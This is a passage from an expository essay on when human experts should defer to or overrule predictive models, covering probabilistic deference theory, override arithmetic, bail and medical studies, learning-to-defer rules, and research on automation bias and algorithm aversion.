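Lackey uses this possibility against the track-record argument. Someone who follows an authority except when certain it is wrong may do better than someone who always follows it. If the model is also 90% accurate in the 200 cases where the doctor is sure, following the doctor in those cases would correct 19 of the model's mistakes and introduce 9 new ones, raising overall accuracy from 90% to 91%. But if the doctor were right in only 80% of those cases, following them would correct 16 mistakes and introduce 36, and overall accuracy would fall to 88%. Overruling the model helps only if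 the doctor, when sure, is right more often than the model is on the same cases. Feeling sure doesn't guarantee that, as Kahneman found when assessing future officers.

Bokros replies that a person who can reliably tell when a source is wrong is better placed than the source to judge those claims, so the source is not an authority on them. By this definition, the track-record argument still holds, because it covers only claims that the source judges better. But the doctor still has to find out which claims those are, and cannot do so from the model's overall record.

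### Uncertainty about who is better

Doctors are rarely certain that a model is a better judge than they are. Bokros proposes a rule for this situation, called weighted deference. Let *m* be the model's probability for some claim, *d* the doctor's, and *w* the doctor's confidence that the model is the better judge of it. The doctor's new probability should be

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *d*.

Suppose the model gives a 90% probability of a disease and the doctor gives 30%. If the doctor is 80% sure that the model is the better judge, the doctor's new probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the doctor is 99% sure, it is about 0.89. The doctor adopts the model's probability exactly only when *w* is 1, meaning the doctor is certain that the model is the better judge. Since nobody should be that certain, Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is correct in nearly all cases, although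 a person's own opinion often gets very little weight.

The rule works only if the doctor has no evidence that the model lacks, because an average always lies between the two probabilities. If a doctor and a model start from even odds and each reach 80% from separate evidence, their combined probability should be about 94%, as it was for the two independent experts who agreed, but the average is still 80%. Averaging suits two judges who interpret the same scan, but if they have independent evidence, their odds should be multiplied.

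When a person does have information that the authority lacks, they should ideally believe what the authority would believe after learning it. This can be hard to guess. Bokros imagines an amateur detective who finds a clue that seems to incriminate one suspect. The police know much more about the case, and given what they know, the clue might point to someone else. The detective should hand over the clue and then ask the police what they think. Likewise, a doctor with an extra test result may do best to enter it and run the model again, if the model can use it.

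### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers who treat beliefs as probabilities have tried to define deference exactly. Under the standard principle, called Reflection, a person who learns an expert's probabilities should adopt them. If the expert gives rain a probability of 70%, the person should too.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose a patient wants to defer to whichever doctor in a hospital is best informed. That doctor is Adams, who is only 70% sure of being the best informed. No other doctor has exactly the same opinions as Adams, so if the patient supposes that the expert holds those opinions, the patient must be certain that Adams is the expert. But Reflection requires the patient to copy all of Adams's probabilities, including the 70%. The patient cannot be both certain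 and 70% sure, so Reflection makes it impossible to defer to Adams, even though a little self-doubt is no reason to ignore a good doctor.

A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning what the expert's actual probabilities are. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and a source always gives 80% to the wrong one. Anyone who knew this pattern and saw the source's probabilities could work out the right disease, and so could the source if it learned its own probabilities. The source therefore satisfies New Reflection, even though a doctor who acted on its actual probabilities would treat the wrong disease every time.

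### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues instead define deferring to an expert as preferring that every decision be made with the expert's probabilities rather than your own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney, though the expert supplies only the probabilities and you still decide how bad each mistake would be.

They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Let *X* be any quantity, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital, and let *t* be any threshold. Total trust requires that

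your estimate of *X*, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, is also at least *t*.

The same holds with "at most" in both places. For a yes-or-no question, *X* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so an estimate of *X* is a probability that the answer is yes. If you learn that the expert gives cancer at least a 10% chance, you should too. You don't have to match the expert's exact figure, which Reflection would require.

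A source can meet this weaker condition while doubting its own judgment. Suppose you think diseases A and B are equally likely, and a source gives A a probability of 90% when the patient has A and gives B 80% when the patient has B. Either way, the source is closer to the truth than you are, so you should prefer to use its probabilities. It satisfies total trust but not Reflection, because learning that it gives A 90% should make you certain that the patient has A, not 90% confident.

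Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure. Dorst and colleagues count a measure as reasonable if you get the best expected score by reporting your honest estimate. The Brier score is one such measure, but they show that expecting the expert to have a better Brier score is not enough for total trust. So even if a model beats a hospital's doctors on the Brier score, the hospital may be wrong to base every decision on the model's probabilities alone.

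### Can a miscalibrated model earn total trust?

An overconfident model can provide far more information about patients than a person has and still lead to a worse decision. In the earlier example, the operation is worth performing only when the chance of disease is above 86%. If half of 1,000 patients have the disease, such a model might give 500 patients a 90% chance of disease when only 400 of them are sick, and the other 500 a 10% chance when 100 of them are sick. Its Brier score would be 0.17, better than the 0.25 of someone who knows only that half the patients are sick. That person would operate on nobody, leaving 500 sick patients untreated, for 500 units of harm. Acting on the model's probabilities would lead to 100 needless operations and leave 100 sick patients untreated, for 100 × 6 + 100 = 700 units.

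The model fails total trust because someone who learns that its estimate is at least 90% should be only 80% confident. The hospital can correct this by reading 90% as 80% and 10% as 20%. The corrected model would recommend no operations at this threshold, but it would help with decisions that need less certainty.

A model does not have to be perfectly calibrated to earn total trust, however. Dorst and colleagues give an example that fits a different model, which assigns 250 patients a 100% chance of disease, 500 a 60% chance and 250 a 0% chance. Everyone in the first group is sick and nobody in the last group is, but only half of the middle group is, so 60% is too high. Even so, 500 of the 750 patients assigned at least 60% are sick (67%), as are 250 of the 750 assigned at most 60% (33%). The model therefore earns total trust on whether a patient has the disease.

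Suppose a needless treatment is 1.2 times as bad as a missed case, so that treatment is worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above about 55%. The model's exaggeration changes decisions only when this threshold lies between 50% and 60%. Since it does here, the exaggeration leads to treating the whole middle group.

| Who decides | Needless treatments | Missed cases | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
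| Someone who knows only that half are sick | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| The model's probabilities | 250 | 0 | 300 |
| Someone who reads the model's 60% as 50% | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The model's probabilities are better than no information, and a person who knows how the model errs does better still. Total trust means preferring the model's probabilities to those a person had before seeing its output. After seeing the output, they can still use what they know about the model's faults.

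An exaggerated probability in the middle of a model's range is tolerable if more reliable outputs above and below it compensate. The model's highest probability has no outputs above it, so the event must happen at least that often in the cases that receive it. Likewise, the event must happen no more often than the lowest probability in the cases that receive that one. A model that halves every probability fails at the bottom of the range, while one that is too cautious in both directions passes. A hospital deciding how far to trust a model should therefore be most careful to check the cases that receive its highest and lowest probabilities.

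## When an expert should overrule a model

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians with formulas, also gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. In his example, an equation predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor's doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears this should stop relying on the equation, however good its record. Broken legs are so rare that the data used to build the equation probably included none, so its prediction does not take the injury into account.

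The doctor has private information, meaning facts about a case that the expert has and the model does not. Whether it justifies overruling the model depends on how strong it is. The equation's 90% amounts to odds of 9 to 1 that the professor goes out. If a broken leg is, say, 200 times as common among similar people who stay in as among those who go out, the odds become 9 to 200, or about a 4% chance of going out, and the doctor should overrule the equation. If the doctor had noticed only that the professor sounded tired, and that is twice as common among those who stay in, the odds would fall to 9 to 2, or about 82%. The best guess would still be that he goes out, so the doctor should keep the equation's prediction.

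Most private information is not a good enough reason to overrule a model. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a test of how often real exceptions occur. The psychology department at the University of Oregon planned to reject graduate applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off, without reading their files. For one year, Dawes secretly passed on to the admissions committee any low-scoring applicant who had a strength that the numbers missed. His colleagues did not notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was another applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

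### What overrides cost

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 850 right. An expert then reverses 100 of its answers, chosen at random. This corrects about 15 wrong answers but makes about 85 right answers wrong, so the number of correct answers falls to about 850 + 15 − 85 = 780.

An expert who chooses well can do better than that. If the expert overrides *n* cases and a share *h* of them are the model's errors, the number of right answers changes by

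*n* × *h* − *n* × (1 − *h*) = *n* × (2*h* − 1).

When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the model helps only if more than half the overrides correct the model's errors. That is hard to achieve because only 15% of the model's answers are wrong. If 60 of the 100 overrides correct errors, the number of right answers rises from 850 to 870. If only 40 do, it falls to 830, even though the expert has found errors at well over twice the rate expected by chance.

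The formula also gives a limit on how often an expert can override the model without making decisions less accurate overall. This model makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases, so an expert who overrides it more than 300 times will lower accuracy even if they catch every error. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the limit is 40 overrides in 1,000 cases.

The threshold for overruling a model changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is worthwhile to override a verdict of "healthy" when more than one in ten of the patients affected are ill, but a verdict of "ill" only when more than nine in ten are healthy. A hospital might therefore let its doctors freely add patients to the model's list of people who are ill, but ask for strong reasons before they remove one.

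Expertise can lead people to overrule a model too often. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which of several baseball players had won an annual award. They were told, correctly, that the player whose team had finished highest won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed this rule less often. On average, both groups got fewer right than they would have by always following the rule.

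Dawes and colleagues recommend adding experts' extra cues to the model instead of letting experts adjust its output. If intensive-care doctors think a patient's general appearance matters, they can rate it on a scale, and past cases will show how much weight the rating deserves. In a 1989 study, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes more accurately than the APACHE-II scoring system did. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors could. Adding cues to the model works when they occur often enough to test. A broken leg is too rare to include in the equation, so someone has to be able to overrule the model when one occurs.

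### Testing whether experts know something extra

Before a hospital decides how freely its doctors may override a model, it could find out whether they have useful information that the model lacks. Comparing the doctors' accuracy with the model's cannot show this, because a doctor may have such information and still make more mistakes overall.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that does not depend on who is more accurate. Let *X* be the information available to the model, *Ŷ* the expert's prediction and *Y* what actually happened. The test starts from the hypothesis that

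*Y* is independent of *Ŷ*, given *X*.

The expert's opinion does not improve a prediction that already takes into account all the information the model uses. The test has four steps.

1. Find pairs of past cases in which *X* is the same, so that the model cannot tell the two apart.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and on heads swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled record, then repeat the shuffling many times.
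4. Compare the real record with the shuffled ones. If the expert had no private information, it should look like a typical shuffle. If it contains fewer errors than almost all of them, reject the hypothesis.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, seen at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% met this definition.

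| Who decides | Patients admitted | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

If the hospitals had admitted everyone with a score above 1, they would have caught almost as many serious cases as the doctors did and sent more of the other patients home. That seems to support letting the score decide.

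The shuffling test, by contrast, suggested that the doctors used information beyond the model's nine inputs. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed admission. There were 44 such pairs, and in 42 of them the doctors had admitted the right patient. Without additional information, they would have had an even chance of getting each pair right, and the chance of getting at least 42 of the 44 right would be about one in 18 billion.

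The doctors evidently had information that the score did not include. For example, they may have asked about blood thinners, which are not among the nine inputs. No model restricted to those inputs could capture this information, however sophisticated, but a model with access to more of the patient's record might.

The doctors had useful information but still sent home only 24% of the patients who could safely have left, so the result does not show that they should override the score whenever they like. A hospital might do better to start from the score and ask doctors for specific facts that it omits.

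The test is also less reliable when the decision affects the outcome. An admitted patient might undergo a procedure they would have managed without at home, and the admission would then count as correct. Alur and colleagues point out that this is less of a worry because a specialist, and usually not the emergency doctor, decides on the procedure, but they acknowledge that the method does not otherwise allow for it. The test can also fail to find private information because there are too few cases. With only 100 pairs drawn from the same patients, the evidence fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

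### The outcomes that courts never see

Hospitals can find out what happened to many of the patients they sent home, but courts cannot observe what the defendants they detain would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

The problem makes it hard to compare judges with an algorithm. Suppose an algorithm would release a certain 100 defendants. Judges released 80 of them and detained the other 20. Of the 80 released, eight missed a court date or were arrested again. If none of the 20 would have done so, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 8%. If all of them would have, it would be 28%. Assuming that the 20 would have behaved like the other 80 gives 10%, but this also assumes that the judges learned nothing useful about whom to detain, and whether they did is the question at issue.

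Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences between judges to get around this. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where the judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty. Judges working similar shifts therefore see a similar mix of defendants, but some release many more than others. If one judge released everybody, no outcomes would be missing, and the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for the whole pool.

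When no judge releases every defendant, researchers can extend the trend from the most lenient judges. Suppose 12% of released defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 80%, and 13% do under judges who release 90%. A straight line through those points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. Angelova and colleagues made this estimate for all defendants, then repeated it for defendants with risk scores below each of a series of cut-offs. From these estimates, they could work out roughly how much misconduct there would have been at any given release rate if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

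They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they had the algorithm release the 85% it rated safest. A judge who prefers to release more people but ranks defendants as the algorithm does will therefore match its results, and only a judge who ranks them differently can do better or worse.

### Judges who override an algorithm

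The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for things such as age, previous convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for risk of new crime. The judges also saw a report with facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. They usually decided from this report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. They overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

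Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random, though this estimate is much less certain (its standard error is 14 points).

Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% got into trouble. If the city had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have got into trouble. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate changes it a lot, but it suggests that judges were often detaining the wrong people.

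The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck alone doesn't explain this, because judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half. The estimates for single judges were still too noisy to say exactly who belonged to the 10%, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm with the rest, whom they call high-skill.

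The high-skill group overrode the algorithm about as often as the other group, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded inputs. The groups did not clearly differ in years of experience, politics or legal training, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. For each group, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, much as Goldberg's psychologists did worse than the formulas that copied them. The high-skill judges did better than their model, so whatever they added beyond those inputs must have been useful.

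Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted much. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict trouble. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

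The low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The release rate of high-skill judges hardly changed.

Part of the high-skill judges' advantage may have come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They set money bail less often and more often required supervision, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If those conditions kept some defendants out of trouble, their defendants would have lower misconduct rates even if the judges were no better at telling who was dangerous. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust, since it held when the researchers counted only new arrests for violent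 crime and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. The share of judges who did worse rose to 95% when the researchers used a more sophisticated algorithm with the same inputs.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It analysed 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, from a trial that randomly chose whether the judge would see the output of the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

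Randomisation avoids the selective labels problem in a different way. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and the same unknown number of defendants in each, *N*, would get into trouble if given a signature bond.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Given a signature bond | 750 | 740 |
| Of these, got into trouble | 150 | 140 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 260 |
| Of these, would have got into trouble | *N* − 150 | *N* − 140 |
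| Unnecessary cash bail | 400 − *N* | 400 − *N* |

Nobody can say how many bail decisions were unnecessary, because *N* is unknown. But comparing the two groups cancels out *N*, so we can still say that in this invented example the tool leads to ten fewer misses and no increase in unnecessary bail.

In the real trial, the tool made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge made the same choice as the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 75% after seeing it, but the extra agreement did not clearly reduce either kind of mistake.

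The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its performance. But the range was narrow enough to show that the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. It would also have made more mistakes overall in predicting violent crime. They then gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Newer models might do better, but the researchers did not test them.

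Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that, if the aim was to predict new crimes, the judge should follow the tool only when it rated a defendant as fairly high risk for both missing court and committing a new crime, and also warned of violence. Even this rule would have improved accuracy only very slightly. The data were interim and covered about 40% of the cases in the trial.

### Why the two bail studies disagree

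The studies differ most in how they treat leniency. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested whether judges or the algorithm were better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations without adjusting them, and these were stricter than the judge's decisions. In cases that the judge decided without the tool, the tool recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge required it 25% of the time.

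A strict rule will look inaccurate when the harm it guards against is rare. Only about 5% of the Dane County cases led to a new violent offence, so someone who never asked for cash bail would be right about violence in the great majority of cases. A tool that imposes bail in more than a third of cases will do badly on that measure, even if it ranks defendants well. With a more lenient cut-off, the tool might have matched or outperformed the judge.

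The judges may also have differed. The city's figures cover 62 judges, while the Dane County trial compared one judge's decisions with and without the tool. If that judge resembled the city's best 10%, both results could be correct. The Dane County judge may also have learned more at the hearing than the city's judges, who had usually decided beforehand.

The two studies also examined different tools. One was an algorithm the city had built from local cases and updated several times, and the other was the Public Safety Assessment, which courts in many parts of the United States use. A county deciding whether to let its judges override a tool therefore cannot take its answer from either study. It would have to compare its own judges with its own tool, preferably at the same release rate.

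### Overrides outside the courts

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from a model that uses county records. They must investigate the reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong values for some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these with the scores the model should have produced. They reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when this meant asking a supervisor. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, and apparently noticed that some of the scores did not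 fit.

This is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence about whether they improve on a model that is working properly. Another study of the same hotline, from 2022, found that the rates at which staff investigated reports about Black and white children differed by 9%, compared with 20% if they had always followed the model. A smaller gap may be fairer, but it does not show that staff picked out more of the children in danger. Checking that is difficult because the model predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from home, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

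Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees. In another study, most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less closely than other patients do, possibly because doctors know when a guideline does not fit.

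### Passing cases to the expert

An institution can also decide in advance which cases should go to a person. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, and here it is the model that defers. Write *x* for what the model knows about a case. The rule is to pass the case to the expert if

P(expert is right, given *x*) > P(model is right, given *x*),

and to let the model decide otherwise. If the expert's time is expensive, the expert's chance has to be higher by some margin. If some mistakes are worse than others, the rule should compare expected costs instead of chances of being right.

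Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are unusual.

| | Routine cases (800) | Unusual cases (200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% right | 65% right | 850 |
| Expert | 80% right | 75% right | 790 |
| Model on routine cases, expert on unusual ones | 90% right | 75% right | 870 |

The expert is less accurate than the model overall but still adds 20 correct answers. Cases are divided between them only by type, so nobody has to spot a particular mistake by the model.

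To learn a rule for when an expert should overrule a model, an institution needs past cases that record the information the model would have used, what the expert decided and what turned out to be true. The expert should have decided without seeing the model's answer, or the record will not show how well the expert does alone. Ordinary records often lack one of these. Bail records, for example, do not show what detained defendants would have done if released.

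The records also have to be large. If an expert who is right 75% of the time has judged only 20 cases of some unusual kind, the expert's measured accuracy on them could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. That error is as large as the expert's advantage in the table, so the rule might well send those cases to whichever of the expert and the algorithm is less accurate. Pooling several experts' records gives more data but hides the differences between the experts. A rule based on the average of the city's 62 judges would send few cases to any of them, including the ones who outperform the algorithm.

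Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) encountered these difficulties in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, which uses data from free health checks for couples in China planning a pregnancy. Doctors had judged which couples were at risk of an abnormal birth. Some flagged almost everyone and others almost nobody, so the doctors' average was misleading. Suppose one doctor catches 50% of the risky pregnancies and raises false alarms for 10% of the others, while a more cautious colleague catches 90% and raises false alarms for 50%. On average, they catch 70% and raise false alarms for 30%. A model that could match either doctor exactly by adjusting its cut-off might catch 78% at that same false alarm rate. It would appear to beat the doctors even though it was no better than either of them.

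Feng and colleagues therefore compared the model with each doctor separately. They replaced a doctor only when strong statistical evidence showed that the model could catch more risky pregnancies without raising more false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms without missing more risky pregnancies. The model replaced 46% of the doctors. On new cases, this mixture of doctors and model caught 46.6% more of the risky pregnancies than the doctors alone, with 10.1% fewer false alarms. The researchers also tried choosing between doctor and model case by case, as learning to defer does, but this worked no better than choosing doctor by doctor. The typical doctor in their data had made only about 400 diagnoses, which is little data for learning which kinds of cases each doctor diagnoses well.

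Learning to defer also cannot handle the case of Meehl's professor. The rule sorts cases using only the model's inputs, which are the same whether or not the professor has a broken leg. It would therefore leave his case with the equation, which would still predict that he will go to the cinema. An institution that uses such a rule still has to let people take a case back from the model when they learn of a rare and decisive fact.

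## How experts behave when a model advises them

Letting doctors overrule a model helps patients only if the doctors do it at the right times. They can fail in two opposite ways, and the same doctor can do both. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is better than the alternative.

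### Trusting a machine too much

Research on automation bias began with aircraft. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested people on simulated flights with an automated aid that was usually right. Some people missed a problem because the aid had not flagged it, and others followed a wrong instruction from the aid even though their instruments contradicted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the same bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

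Doctors have been getting a simple form of algorithmic advice for years, because many machines that record a patient's heartbeat also print a diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of recordings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of the cases, and about 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

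Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

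| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the product was wrong. Such errors would be less common in a clinic than in the test, since few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong about 12 mammograms in 40. But the test suggests that radiologists are much less accurate on the cases where a product they trust fails.

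### Trusting a machine too little

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict how well business students would do, using facts from the students' applications. Participants could bet a bonus on human predictions or on a statistical model's. In the first experiment, about two thirds of those who had not seen the model at work chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Seeing the model make mistakes made people less willing to choose it, even when they had seen that its mistakes were smaller than their own.

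Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found nearly the opposite in 2019. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received some advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight given to advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 70 kg, is advised that the answer is 80 kg and settles on 74 kg has moved 40% of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. In one experiment, people gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

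These results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. People seem to expect machines to be accurate and then judge them harshly for visible mistakes. Neither reaction depends much on whether the model makes fewer mistakes than the person would, which is what matters. Aversion also appears in medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already thought.

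### Agreement is not always deference

A doctor who makes the same wrong diagnosis as a model may have reached it independently. Researchers therefore need to know what the doctor would have diagnosed without the model to isolate automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a measure that Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. It counts only the cases in which a person first had the right answer and then switched to the model's wrong one.

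In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without an AI system, at least four weeks apart. In 93 of the AI-assisted readings, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the system. But in 81 of these, the same pathologist had also been wrong without it, so only 12 were changes from right to wrong. Across all 5,264 assisted readings, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right.

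A model's advice can occasionally mislead experts and still help them far more than it harms them. The balance depends on how often the advice is wrong, and in experiments with planted errors, the experimenter chooses that rate in advance.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone. But they did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

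People working with an AI system tended to be more accurate than either alone when the people were better at the task than the system, but less accurate than the system alone when the system was better. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when advice about it is wrong. Working together reduced accuracy in tasks that involved choosing an answer. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, looked more promising, but there were few of them.

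The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most professionals had used a capable language model. Models now outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, more experts now do work where adding a person to the model lowers accuracy.

People do not always benefit from an AI's help, even when they are better at the task than the AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results in social science. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to it. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams, but no better than the teams without AI.

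### Planting errors in a doctor's advice

The most direct way to test for automation bias is to give some doctors bad advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious mistakes into three of the six recommendations.

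Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it averaged about 62% on the three with flawed advice. The same calculation for the physicians' top choice of diagnosis also gives about 62%. The physicians given flawed advice evidently did not copy every answer, but it still lowered their scores despite the training.

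Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this was the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result or a wrong opinion from a colleague will also make more mistakes, but that would not show a bias towards the source. The trial's design gives their objection some support, because no group received wrong advice from a human. The trial also had no group without advice, so part of the gap may exist because the second group missed out on help, rather than because wrong advice harmed it.

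An earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues tested whether the apparent source of advice affected doctors reading chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as the output of an AI system. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered the doctors' accuracy whichever label it had.

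The label mattered in a much larger experiment with teachers. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, and varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient and whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI system. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. In one version it describes, four of five parts were ticked as correct and were worth eight points in total, but the mark on the page was five. Teachers were more likely to let a mark that was too harsh stand if they thought it came from AI, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

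This result is harder to attribute to wrong information, because the information was the same under both labels and the teachers could check the sum themselves. They may have assumed that a machine would add correctly, whereas a colleague might be strict. The two experiments suggest that experts accept bad advice from both people and machines, and that in some jobs they check a machine's advice less carefully.

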